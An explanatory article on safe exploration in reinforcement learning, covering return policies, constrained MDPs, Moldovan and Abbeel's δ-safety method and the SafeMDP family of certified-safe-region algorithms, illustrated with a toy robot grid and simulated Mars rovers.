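# Keeping reinforcement-learning policies in safe states: return policies and hand-written constraints

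## Safe states, recoverable states and constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. At first it does not know what its actions lead to, so it has to try them, and on a real machine some trials do damage that no later action can repair. Safe exploration is the study of how a program can keep learning without doing such damage.

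Two families of methods restrict what the learner may try. One allows only states from which the learner can return to a known starting point. The other imposes limits written by people, such as a legal rule, a temperature range or a budget. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) points out that people keep a way back open without being told to. Skiers avoid a slope into a valley with no lift out, and novice pilots of radio-controlled helicopters fly low enough to land safely by shutting off the machine. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical case for written limits, a factory arm that could wreck itself or the plant, or hurt people working nearby, while learning to assemble a new product.

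### A robot on uneven ground

Picture a small wheeled robot on five squares of ground, with the height of each square in brackets:

```
home (3)    ridge (4)         pit (1)
path (3)    low ground (2)
```

The robot can move north, east, south or west. It can roll down any drop but climb only one level at a time. The climbing rule comes from a grid world in Moldovan and Abbeel's experiments. If the robot can't make a move, it stays where it is. Interesting rocks on the low ground are worth 5 points, and those in the pit are worth 10.

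The square the robot stands on is its *state*, and each attempted move is an *action*. A *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, such as "on the ridge, go south" or "on the ridge, go south with probability 0.9". States, actions, rewards and the probabilities of getting from one state to the next make up a *Markov decision process* (MDP) if the next state depends only on the current state and action. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. Most formulations multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so that later rewards count for less.

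The robot starts without a map. *Exploration* means trying actions whose results the robot does not yet know. Many methods encourage exploration with a bonus, an extra reward for moves the robot has little experience of. On these five squares, the bonus makes the robot as likely to enter the pit as the path. If it tries the pit first, it never sees the path.

### Getting back

An MDP is *ergodic* if, from any state, some policy leads to any other state. Moldovan and Abbeel describe this informally as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". The efficiency guarantees of most exploration algorithms depend on this assumption, but most physical systems violate it because they can break. The pit makes the five squares non-ergodic. Without the pit they would be ergodic, because the robot can get from the low ground to the ridge by way of the path and home, even though it cannot climb straight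 back.

*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) defines reversibility for single actions. A policy *strongly reverts* an action if it always ends in the original state, whatever the action's outcome. It *weakly reverts* the action if the original state is one of the states where it may end. An action is *irreversible* over a set of states if no policy even weakly reverts it from any of them. By that standard, "go east" is not irreversible on the five squares, since the robot can undo a move east from home. The problem is going east from the ridge, so a learner has to judge each action together with the state in which it takes it.

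*Learning to Undo* (2025) measures an action's reversibility as the chance of returning to the earlier state within K steps, which a program can estimate as it runs. Each action scores 1 if the robot returns in time and 0 if it doesn't, and the estimate is a running average of these scores. If K is too small, a reversible action can score 0. With K = 2, for example, the drop from ridge to low ground would score 0 because the way round takes three further moves. A worse difficulty is that the scores come from experience, so the robot has to fall into the pit to learn that it is a trap.

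A state is *recoverable* if some available policy leads from it back to a specified safe state or region with at least a chosen probability. The safe place is usually the starting state, or *home state*, and a policy whose only task is to get there is a *return policy*. Requiring certainty would rule out nearly every state, because on real ground some unlucky run of events can always end in a breakdown.

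Removing the unrecoverable squares from the map is not enough to keep the robot safe. Moldovan and Abbeel give a counterexample that carries over to the robot. Suppose each crossing of the ridge has a one-in-ten chance of ending in the pit. After a single crossing, the robot still has a 90 per cent chance of being able to get home, but a policy that crosses twenty times has only a 12 per cent chance of staying out of the pit. A reasonable policy and a reckless one can include the same move from the same square, so Moldovan and Abbeel define safety as a property of whole policies, with a safety level that the user sets.

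Real terrain can also be easier to enter than to leave. The Mars Science Laboratory rover is designed to stay stable at tilts of up to 45 degrees, but it can climb slopes of only 5 degrees without slipping. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore let their simulated rover drive on slopes between −45 and 5 degrees. With a communication delay of 16.6 minutes, the real rover could travel about 20 metres before new instructions reached it, far enough to roll into a crater.

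Being able to return home and avoiding what people have forbidden are different requirements. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) start from states that someone has labelled unsafe. An unlabelled state can still lead unavoidably to a labelled one, as when a robot is sliding towards the pit, so they count a state as safe only if some policy keeps the probability of ever reaching a labelled state below a chosen threshold. Their *backup policy*, which takes over when the task policy proposes too risky an action, does not have to lead home. If nobody labelled the pit, a robot permanently stuck in it would count as safe. Conversely, a robot that flattens a flower bed and drives home has recovered if "home state" refers only to its position, but not if the state also includes the flowers.

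### Rewards with a limit on cost

A *constrained MDP* adds one or more costs to the reward and sets a ceiling on each. With R for the reward, C for the cost, d for the ceiling and s and a for states and actions, the learner looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]  subject to  E[ Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ] ≤ d

where the sums run over time steps and E is the average over all the runs that the policy can produce. A second cost would add a second inequality with its own ceiling. A designer could subtract a penalty from the reward instead, but would then have to guess the right price for a scratched wheel. A ceiling lets the designer say how much scratching is tolerable.

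Optimal policies for such problems may choose actions at random. Suppose the robot can take a short route with reward 10 and wear 2, or a long one with reward 4 and wear 0, and that average wear must not exceed 1. The best policy picks the route by tossing a fair coin, which gives an average reward of 7 and an average wear of exactly 1, although half of its runs cause twice the permitted average wear. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) proved more generally that a problem with M constraints has an optimal randomised policy that uses at most M more actions than a non-randomised one.

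### Every step, most runs, or on average

How strictly to apply a limit is therefore a separate decision from where to set it. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels. A *hard constraint* must hold at every step. A probabilistic constraint must hold with at least a set probability. At the weakest level, the method only encourages compliance, through a penalty or an *expected-cost constraint* like the one above, which limits the average cost over many runs. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways of writing such limits, and small differences in wording among them have large effects.

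If a robot has a 99 per cent probability of staying safe at each step, and the risks are independent, only about 37 per cent of hundred-step runs pass without an accident. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply the probability to the whole run instead, requiring the robot to stay in the safe set from start to finish with at least the stated probability. They stress that this is not equivalent to an expected-cost limit, although such a limit can imply it if the cost is chosen suitably. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is never higher than the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states, so a low limit on the expected number also keeps the probability low. But that limit may be far too strict. If one run in a hundred spends fifty steps in unsafe states and the others spend none, the probability of an accident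 is 0.01 and the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5.

A limit on average cost can also be met while many individual states exceed it. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) reports a simulated robot task with a limit of 10 on expected cost. When the average over a batch of states met the limit, half of the states in the batch still exceeded it. That is harmless for some purposes, but not when each case must meet the limit. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) gives the example of an electric car that must use less energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charging station. An average limit would allow some cars in a fleet to run out of charge on the road.

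### During training or only afterwards

A policy that respects every limit after training may have broken those limits many times while it was learning. These violations are harmless in a simulator, but they have real consequences on a physical machine or with real customers. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) observes that much of the field had worked on policies that are safe after training, and calls safety during training an open problem.

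In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) pursue the stricter aim that the policy used in every training episode must meet the expected-cost limit. They accept poor performance during training, but not unsafe behaviour. Their method needs an initial cautious policy that already meets the limit under every model of the environment that the designer considers plausible. It falls back on this policy whenever the projected cost would exceed the budget.

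Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far expected cost can exceed its limit after each update of a neural-network policy. The bound contains the factor 1/(1−γ)², which is 10,000 at a discount factor of 0.99, so the permitted excess can be very large even for small updates. Nine years later, Mestres and colleagues still say that the usual constrained methods generally do not guarantee compliance throughout learning. Their own method keeps violations, with high probability, within a margin that depends on the bias of its estimates and shrinks as it collects more runs per update. They trained policies in simulation, where a fall does no damage, and then ran them on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a Crazyflie drone without further training. They acknowledge that the working version of their method does not meet some of the assumptions in the proofs.

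Every method needs some knowledge in advance, but the designer can choose what kind to supply. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez conclude that a learner cannot avoid harm completely without outside knowledge of its environment, and Brunke and colleagues trace every guarantee to the assumptions in the problem statement.

### Two tasks for the designer

Moldovan and Abbeel's 2011 workshop paper *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, which shares its title with their later paper, describes which definitions of safety suit which situations. Keeping return possible suits a crawler robot searching an earthquake site, where the danger is getting stuck in rubble. Requiring a minimum expected reward suits a chemical plant that experiments with its settings but must keep covering its expenses. Specifying a fixed set of safe states suits systems simple enough for an expert to describe, such as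 a helicopter for which pilots can give safe ranges of pitch, roll and speed.

Most designers end up with one of two jobs, or a mixture of them. The first is to make sure the system can return to a home state. Designers must name that state and be able to recognise when the system has reached it. They also need either some knowledge of the dynamics, meaning how actions change the state, or people to perform *hard resets*, putting the machine back by hand while it learns the way. The system must be able to return from the goal too, which rules out the 10-point rock in the pit. But designers don't have to foresee each trap. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) presents a learned return policy as a substitute for an ever-longer list of rules, such as one that a robot should avoid hitting itself except when clapping.

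The alternative is to write down what is forbidden. This requires a *constraint list*, the dangers, rules and limits that people have identified, and a way to measure each item. A ban on driving faster than two metres per second needs little more, because a program can check each command before it reaches the wheels. A ban on hitting walls also needs a prediction of where the robot will end up. In Goodall and Belardinelli's system, the guarantee depends on the model used for prediction. If the transition probabilities are known, the system guarantees safety from the start of training. If the model is estimated from data, the guarantee is statistical, and with no model, the only assurance is that learning converges. The list can include harms that don't prevent a return to a safe state, such as damage to the flower bed or an illegal sale, but only if somebody thought of them.

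Return policies and constraints combine easily, since a requirement to be able to return is a constraint, and Moldovan and Abbeel's 2012 method solves a constrained MDP as one step. Work on constraints is older. The theory was well developed by the 1990s, and in 2006 Geibel's *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints* proposed learning algorithms for limits on expected cost and for limits on the probability that a single run exceeds a set cost. Return-based exploration followed in 2011 and 2012, for small worlds with exact planning. In 2017, papers by Achiam and colleagues and by Eysenbach and colleagues introduced versions of both for neural networks.

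| Situation | What people must supply | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown ground where the main danger is getting stuck | Home state, some knowledge of the dynamics | Keep a return policy available |
| Same danger, dynamics unknown, mishaps affordable | Home state, staff for hard resets | Learn the return policy by trial |
| Law or machinery rules out particular actions | Rules that a program can check before acting | Hard constraint at every step |
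| Rare accident, such as a collision | Unsafe states, acceptable probability per run | Probabilistic constraint on the whole run |
| Spending or wear that may vary between runs | A cost measure and a ceiling | Constrained MDP with an expected-cost limit |

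## Planning so that a way home always exists

Before a robot drops off a ridge, it has to estimate whether it could get back, and on unfamiliar ground it can't be certain. In 2012 Moldovan and Abbeel represented this uncertainty as a *belief*, which assigns a probability to every possible version of the environment. In their grid worlds, the robot knows the climbing rule but not the heights of squares it hasn't seen, so its belief covers all the height maps that fit what it has seen. Each new observation rules some maps out.

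A belief of this kind lets the robot predict the outcomes of moves it has never made. Once it has seen the height of a square, it can work out whether it can enter that square from any neighbour of known height. Researchers usually treated the uncertainty about each transition as independent of the rest, because that makes the computation easier. Under that assumption, however, a robot can learn that a move leads to a fall only by making that move.

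### Safety at level δ

Imagine a robot helicopter that experiments in the air until someone recalls it, perhaps because fuel is running low. At that moment it stops exploring and switches to a return policy. An exploration policy is *δ-safe* if the return policy would then get the helicopter home with probability at least δ. The user chooses δ, the *safety level*. Write πₒ for the exploration policy, πᵣ for the return policy, T for the time of the recall and S_T for the state in which the recall finds the learner. Then πₒ is δ-safe if

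there is a πᵣ such that  E_β E[ Pr(πᵣ reaches home from S_T) ] ≥ δ

The inner average is over the places where the learner may be at time T, and E_β averages over the versions of the environment in the belief β. The return policy is fixed before either average is taken, so a single policy has to serve for all these places and versions. For convenience, Moldovan and Abbeel make the recall random, with probability 1 − γ at each step, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.999, the recall comes after about 1,000 steps on average. A fixed recall time also works, as does a stricter requirement to get home within a set number of steps, which would suit a robot with a small battery.

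The definition combines a robot's ignorance of its surroundings and the risk of bad luck in a single number. A robot that is 90 per cent sure the way back is open, and will be stuck for good if it is wrong, has a safety level of 0.9. So does a robot that knows its surroundings perfectly but has a one-in-ten chance of breaking down on any journey home. Only the first robot can improve its odds by looking around before it goes.

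### Three simpler definitions that fail

Moldovan and Abbeel tried three simpler definitions of safety and found a small environment where each one fails.

When moves have uncertain outcomes, a state or action may be neither safe nor unsafe in itself, which is a problem for methods that mark some states or actions as unsafe and forbid them. For example, a robot may reasonably cross the ridge once, but not twenty times. In the original example, two policies start with the same action and pass through the same state. One then alternates between two actions and is safe at level 0.8. The other keeps repeating an action that can lead to a state with no exit, and it ends up there with probability 1. If each move has a certain outcome, this difficulty disappears, because repeating a harmless move adds no risk. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and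 Baumann, 2026) can therefore work with sets of safe states, starting from a region that someone has certified.

The definition of δ-safety requires a single return policy for all possible worlds, because requiring only that each world have some return policy could count a risky trip as perfectly safe. Suppose the robot can go from its start to a place B, from which an upper and a lower route lead on. One route goes home and the other is a dead end, and the robot considers both arrangements equally likely. A return policy exists in either world, so the trip meets the weaker requirement, but the robot doesn't know which world it is in, and whichever route it commits to will fail half the time. Requiring a single policy is cautious, because a robot with a good camera might recognise the right route once it stood at B, and a return policy fixed in advance can't use what the robot sees there.

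Averaging the possible worlds and planning as if the average were real can make an unsafe policy look safe. Suppose a bank is equally likely to be firm enough to climb or too soft. In the average world, each attempt to climb succeeds half the time, so a robot that keeps trying eventually gets up, and the calculated probability of return is 1. In reality, all the attempts turn out the same way, so the probability is 0.5. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example with three states and two equally likely worlds, in which a policy is safe under the average dynamics but unsafe under the belief over the two worlds. They criticize earlier methods for relying on the best estimate of the dynamics and ignoring how uncertain it was.

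### Why exact answers are out of reach

Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether δ-safe policies exist is *NP-hard* in general. An efficient method for an NP-hard problem could also be used to solve a large class of other problems that have no known efficient method, including many in scheduling and logic.

The proof turns a standard logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a question about whether a robot can get home. The puzzle gives a list of clauses, such as "X or Y or not Z", and asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all of them. In the matching environment, the way home passes through a group of three states for each clause, one for each term. The robot can move on from a state only if its term is true. The belief treats all assignments as equally likely. A robot that leaves home, goes to the far end of this route and waits there has some chance of getting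 back if and only if some assignment satisfies every clause. Checking the safety of even this simple policy is therefore as hard as solving the puzzle.

The result rules out an efficient method that gives the exact answer for every environment and every belief, unless P = NP. Efficient methods may still exist for special cases, or for finding some of the safe policies but not all. In their 2011 workshop paper, Moldovan and Abbeel had traced the difficulty to uncertainty about the transition probabilities. When these are known, finding the best exploration policy under a safety constraint is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. The problem becomes NP-hard when they are uncertain, even if the rewards are known.

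Newer methods face similar computational limits. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes a method with a step equivalent to clique decision, another NP-hard problem, and replaces that step with a fast approximation.

### A penalty for uncertainty

To plan faster, Moldovan and Abbeel use a method that rejects some safe policies. It plans with the average dynamics but subtracts a penalty wherever an action's outcome is uncertain. The penalty is large enough to make the result a lower bound on the true safety level, so any policy that meets the safety requirement with the penalty included is safe.

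To see where the penalty comes from, take an action a in state s. Let P(s′) be the true probability that it leads to state s′, which the learner doesn't know, and let p(s′) be the average of P(s′) over the belief. Let V(s′) be the true probability of getting home from s′. Planning with p in place of P introduces an error of

E_β[ Σ (P(s′) − p(s′)) V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states. V depends on the unknown world as well, which makes the exact error hard to compute. But V is a probability, so it lies between 0 and 1. In the worst case, V is 1 for the states that the action reaches less often than the average suggests, and 0 for the states that it reaches more often. The error can therefore never fall below

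σ(s, a) = Σ E_β[ min(0, P(s′) − p(s′)) ]

This σ is zero if the learner knows exactly what the action does, and negative otherwise.

The theorem in the conference proceedings version of Moldovan and Abbeel's paper misprints max where the algorithm has min. The full version, last revised on 6 July 2012, has min in both places. Because deviations from an average sum to zero, max would give a positive number of the same size, and the learner would receive a bonus for being uncertain.

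A simple move shows which version is right. In the grid worlds a move either works every time or never works, depending on heights that the robot may not have seen. Suppose the robot gives it a probability q of working. On average, then, the robot moves with probability q and stays put with probability 1 − q. If the move does work, the true probability of staying put is 0, which is 1 − q less than average. If it doesn't, the true probability of moving is 0, which is q less than average. Weighting each shortfall by how likely it is gives

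σ = −q(1 − q) − (1 − q)q = −2q(1 − q)

which is minus twice the variance of the move's success. At q = 0.8 the penalty is 0.32.

For the bank that is equally likely to be firm or soft, each attempt to climb carries a penalty of 0.5. In the average world the robot needs two attempts on average, so the estimated probability of getting home is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. The true probability is 0.5, so the estimate is far too low, but it is a valid lower bound. With max in the formula, the same calculation gives a probability of 2.

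### The algorithm

At every step the robot goes through the same cycle.

1. It takes its current state as home, updates its belief with what it has just seen, and computes the average dynamics, the exploration bonuses and the penalties σ.
2. It looks for the best return policy. This is an ordinary MDP with the average dynamics, a reward of 1 for reaching home and the penalty σ for each action on the way. The value v(s) of the solution is a lower bound on the probability of getting home from state s.
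3. It plans its exploration by solving a constrained MDP, which maximises the expected total of rewards and exploration bonuses subject to

   E[ Σ γᵗ ( (1 − γ) v(sₜ) + γ σ(sₜ, aₜ) ) ] ≥ δ

4. It makes one move, observes the result and starts again, until no bonuses are left.

The factor 1 − γ in the constraint is the probability of a recall at each step, so the first term averages v over the states the robot may be in when it is recalled. The second term penalizes uncertainty about the outward journey. The method is practical because the return policy affects the constraint only through v, so the robot can find the best way back first and then treat v as fixed while it plans its exploration. Both problems are linear programs whose unknowns are the expected number of times the robot takes each action in each state.

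As in other constrained MDPs, the best exploration policy usually chooses some of its actions at random. In the experiments, following it exactly sometimes made the robot wander aimlessly. The robot therefore takes the safest of the actions that the policy might choose in its current state.

Because of the first step of the cycle, home is wherever the robot is when it plans, not where the mission began. At a safety level of 1 this makes no difference, because a robot that can undo every move can retrace its whole journey. At lower levels the risks can add up from one plan to the next, although most moves over familiar ground carry none. A safety level of 0.98 for each plan therefore doesn't guarantee 0.98 for the whole mission. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, warn against such step-by-step guarantees in general. Their own method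 has to keep the entire run safe with high probability.

### Grid worlds

Moldovan and Abbeel's first experiments use rectangular grids in which each square has a height from 1 to 5, all equally likely. When the robot enters a square, it sees the heights of all the squares around it. Its exploration bonus for a move grows with the number of unknown squares the move would reveal. For comparison, a second robot pursues the same bonus with no safety constraint. The second robot's method is adapted from R-max, an exploration method that gives the largest possible reward to anything unfamiliar.

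On one small map, the constrained robot sees everything, while the unconstrained one gets stuck with part of the map unseen. Another map shows the value of replanning. At first the constrained robot does not move south-east because it has found no way back. After exploring elsewhere and seeing more of the map, it finds a way back and makes the move. The unconstrained robot's second move happens to be safe, but its third traps it.

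On another map, the penalty makes the method more cautious than δ requires. Moving east would reveal a lot, but the way back depends on an unknown square. One of that square's five possible heights would block the return, so the move is safe at level 0.8. A robot with δ = 1 rightly stays away, but so does a robot with δ = 0.8, because the method makes the move only at δ = 0.6 or below.

The gap comes from the formula for σ. Each attempt to return incurs a penalty of 0.32, and in the average world, where an attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, the robot needs 1.25 attempts on average. The total penalty is 0.4, which leaves an estimated probability of return of 0.6. For any all-or-nothing way back with a true probability of return q, the estimate is 2q − 1, so the method overestimates the probability of failure by a factor of two, as Moldovan and Abbeel acknowledge. A user who wants to allow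 true risks of up to 20 per cent on such moves would have to set δ to 0.6, and would then take a larger risk wherever the estimate is more accurate.

Another experiment used random grids, ranging from 1,000 grids of 10 by 10 squares to 20 grids of 40 by 40, with some squares turned into walls to vary how easily a robot could get trapped. The constrained robot typically uncovered more of the map than the unconstrained robots.

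### Simulated Mars

The larger experiment uses real elevation data for a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 5,000 squares with 20-metre sides. A simulated rover starts with a rough map made from orbit, accurate to about a quarter of a metre. It measures heights more precisely as it drives, with less error at close range. The slope limits are those of the Mars Science Laboratory.

Moldovan and Abbeel ran the rover for 15,000 steps at several safety levels. They tracked how much it learned by the fall in *entropy*, a measure of its uncertainty about the heights.

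| Safety constraint | Fall in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| δ = 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| δ = 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| δ = 0.98, average dynamics without penalty | About as poor as with no constraint | 2.6 seconds |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

Even the strictest of these constraints more than doubled what the rover learned, and the loosest increased it elevenfold. Without a constraint, the rover heads wherever the expected information is greatest. Here that soon took it into a crater it could not climb out of, with thousands of steps left and little new to look at. A landscape with such craters is not ergodic, so the usual efficiency guarantees do not apply. Among the constrained rovers, those allowed to take more risk learned more.

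The rover that planned with the average dynamics and no penalty did about as badly as the one with no constraint, although its δ was 0.98. The problem with the soft bank therefore also arises on realistic terrain, where a constraint that ignores uncertainty can provide almost no protection.

The exact figures are weak evidence because Moldovan and Abbeel report only one result for each safety level, all on the same stretch of ground. A rover with δ = 0.70 may have succeeded partly by luck. But a later experiment supports the same conclusion. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tests a different method on a smaller area, 120 by 70 metres, at the same Martian coordinates. A rover that avoided unsafe ground but did not have to preserve a way back soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target.

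The Mars experiment could not use δ = 1, which would require a guaranteed return. The simulated heights follow bell curves, so there is always some chance that an impassable slope will keep the rover from returning.

The planning times come from a Python program with a commercial solver. The constraint made planning about three to seven times slower, and at ten seconds a step, planning 15,000 steps takes nearly two days. A ten-second delay per step would be too long for a helicopter in flight, but it is tolerable for a rover that needs more than 15 minutes to cross one 20-metre square, provided its onboard computer can plan quickly enough.

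### Small worlds and a trusted model

The method has to consider every state separately, which limits it to small worlds. The Mars grid has 5,000 states, and in 2011 Moldovan and Abbeel expected an efficient implementation to handle 10,000 or more. A robot arm with seven joints would have ten million states even if each joint could take only ten positions. Wendl and colleagues say that this whole family of methods, including later ones, is computationally hard to scale to problems with many dimensions. Their own method works with continuous states, has run on real hardware, and includes a term closely related to σ. Finding the highest cost that their cautious policy could incur under any plausible model would require an intractable search through all the models, so they use a single model and add a penalty to the cost wherever that model is uncertain. This is meant to keep the cost within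 a limit, but it doesn't protect the ability to get home.

The other limit is that the designer has to know beforehand what kinds of hazard exist, though not where they are. Roderick and colleagues point out that Moldovan and Abbeel's learner starts with a function that computes the dynamics from observable features. The Mars rover is uncertain about the heights, but its model assumes that slope alone determines where it can drive. Soft sand on a gentle incline would trap it, and the calculated safety level would not account for that risk, because no world in its belief contains soft sand.

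Researchers have since shifted this burden without removing it. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) lets a robot discover which states are unsafe when its moves have random outcomes, and still requires a way back at every stage. The method assumes that the robot knows the probabilities of those outcomes and starts in a region where it can always stay safe. A robot can also learn its return policy by trial and error without a model, but some of the trials will leave it stranded.

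## Expanding a certified safe region from a known start

A robot can often tell that a place is safe before going there by measuring the ground nearby. If the ground under its wheels is nearly level and slopes in the area change only gradually, there can't be a cliff one metre ahead. Several methods use this kind of inference. The robot starts in a few states that people know to be safe, takes measurements there, works out which neighbouring states must also be safe, and enters only those. Each new measurement can extend the known safe region.

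*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) applies the idea to MDPs with an algorithm called SafeMDP. It extends SafeOpt, a 2015 algorithm for tuning a machine without trying dangerous settings. SafeOpt can go straight from one setting to any other, but a robot has to travel between states, so SafeMDP also checks that the robot can get to each new state and back.

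### One expansion in numbers

Each state s has a *safety value* r(s), for example how far the slope there falls short of the steepest the robot can manage. The robot must keep to states where r(s) is at least a threshold h. It knows h, but it can learn r only through slightly inaccurate measurements in the states it visits. To judge other states it relies on a *Lipschitz constant* L, the most by which the safety value can change per metre:

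|r(s) − r(s′)| ≤ L · d(s, s′)

where d is the distance between the two states.

Suppose measurements at one spot show that the safety value there is at least 0.9. The threshold is 0.5 and L is 0.2 per metre. In the worst case the value drops by 0.2 with every metre, so it reaches 0.5 after 2 metres, and every state up to 2 metres away is certified. In general, a state s passes if some state s′ in the safe region, with lower bound l(s′), satisfies

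l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h

A measurement at the edge can then push the boundary outwards. If the lower bound there is 0.7, the safe region grows by another metre. If it is 0.55, the region grows by only 25 centimetres, which is too little to add a square on a map of one-metre squares.

Suppose the true constant is 0.4. The measurement then justifies a radius of only 1 metre, and the safety value 2 metres away could be as low as 0.1. The robot still treats the whole 2-metre circle as certified, although three quarters of its area lies beyond the justified radius. Frequent measurements on the way out might reveal the steeper decline, but SafeMDP measures only at the destinations it picks and crosses the ground in between without measuring it. Overestimating the constant is harmless but makes the certified region smaller than necessary. If the true constant were 0.1, the robot could have certified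 a radius of 4 metres.

### Where the lower bound comes from

SafeMDP estimates the safety value with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. For every state it gives a best estimate μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near measured states and grows with distance from them. A *kernel*, chosen by the designer, sets how closely the values at two states go together. The algorithm turns the estimate into an interval

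μ(s) ± √β · σ(s)

where a larger β makes the interval wider and the robot more careful. After each measurement SafeMDP keeps only the part of the new interval that overlaps all the earlier ones, so a lower bound never falls and a certified state stays certified.

### Reaching a state and getting back

A high enough safety value does not by itself let the robot enter a state. Write Sₜ for the states that pass the Lipschitz test in round t, and Ŝₜ for those the robot may enter. A state in Sₜ joins Ŝₜ if

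- one move leads to it from the previous region Ŝₜ₋₁, and
- a path from it back to Ŝₜ₋₁ exists that stays inside Sₜ.

On the five squares, suppose the robot may already enter home and the ridge, and has certified the low ground. The low ground passes the reaching test because the robot can drop to it from the ridge. But the only way back runs through the path square, so the robot may not enter the low ground until it has certified the path as well. The pit fails the return test even if its floor is level.

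Because where every move leads is known in advance, the robot can check for a way back with an ordinary route search instead of Moldovan and Abbeel's linear programs.

SafeMDP takes measurements where they could enlarge the safe region. A state is an *expander* if measuring a value at the top of its interval would certify at least one new state. SafeMDP picks the expander with the widest interval, goes there by the shortest safe route, takes a measurement and recomputes everything. It stops when no expanders remain or when the safety value at every expander is known to within a chosen accuracy ε.

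### The guarantee and its price

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot never enters a state below the threshold during the run. Here δ is the permitted probability of failure, not the safety level in δ-safety. With the same probability, after a finite number of measurements the robot has certified every state that any method could safely reach with measurements of accuracy ε.

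The proof assumes that every move has a certain and known outcome, that the starting states are safe and connected to one another, that L is correct, and that measurement errors have a limit. It also needs a bound B on the *norm* of the safety function, a number that measures how rough the function is relative to the kernel. B enters the formula for β in round t:

βₜ = 2B + 300 γₜ ln³(t/δ)

where γₜ is the most information that t measurements could give about the function. With δ = 0.01 and γₜ = 1, the formula puts β above 234,000 at the hundredth measurement, and the interval extends more than 480 standard deviations in each direction. A robot that took the formula literally would hardly move.

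In their experiment, Turchetta and colleagues therefore set β to 2. Their simulated Mars rover explored a grid of one-metre squares with a crater in one corner and a hill too steep to climb in another. They assumed the rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees and set the threshold at 25 degrees to leave a margin.

In 525 rounds, SafeMDP certified over 80 per cent of the area it could safely reach, with no unsafe move. A version that ignored expanders and measured wherever it was most uncertain was also safe, but explored only a small part of the area. Another rover required a return path but had no safety threshold. Its model treated Mars as flat, so it classed every location as one it could return from, and it drove over the crater's edge. SafeMDP thus needed both the safety threshold and the return requirement, at least on this one stretch of ground. However, the run doesn't test the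 theorem because, besides the small β, the rover used L only to choose expanders and certified states directly from the Gaussian process, whose settings the researchers had to tune.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tested how often this shortcut leads to unsafe choices. They found the shortcut in every implementation of SafeOpt and its relatives that they knew of. When they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function, with a correct Lipschitz bound and a fixed multiplier of 2 standard deviations, it tried something unsafe in 2,862 runs. They then computed the multiplier from a newer and much tighter formula, using the function's true norm and an allowed failure probability of 1 per cent, and none of the 10,000 runs failed. Valid intervals therefore need not be too wide to be useful, but computing them requires the function's norm,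 which is unknown for real functions.

### Cheaper certification

Gaussian processes are also slow. Their computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so doubling the measurements makes the computation take eight times as long. In September 2026 Murali and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the measurements within a fixed distance λ of each state. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, keeps running totals for every square of the map. A new measurement changes only the totals of nearby squares, and this update does not slow down as data accumulate.

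The method requires only L and a limit on the measurement noise, not a bound on the norm. But a measurement taken at distance λ can differ from the value at the state by up to L · λ, so the error margin always includes this amount. With L = 0.2 and λ = 1 metre, the margin never drops below 0.2, and the average would have to exceed 1.1 to establish the lower bound of 0.9 in the example above. The region therefore grows more slowly per measurement, though faster per second of computing.

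On Martian terrain with a slope limit of 29 degrees, CoLSafe-MDP finished its exploration phase in 0.79 seconds, against 10.73 seconds for a Gaussian-process method descended from SafeMDP. CoLSafe-MDP made no unsafe moves and the older method made one. Murali and colleagues also report 1,979 certified states against 674, but 1,979 is more than the 1,600 squares in the 40-by-40 grid they describe, a sixth of which are unsafe, so the size of the gain in territory is unclear. They also reused the constant L = 0.08 from experiments on randomly generated grids, so their theorem applies to the Mars run only if 0.08 is also right for that terrain.

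### Moves with random outcomes

SafeMDP and CoLSafe-MDP both assume that each action takes a robot to the intended state, but a robot on sand or ice may skid. Safe Stochastic Explorer, which Shinde and colleagues published in February 2026, keeps the unknown safety function and the Gaussian process but changes the tests for whether the robot can reach a state and return from it.

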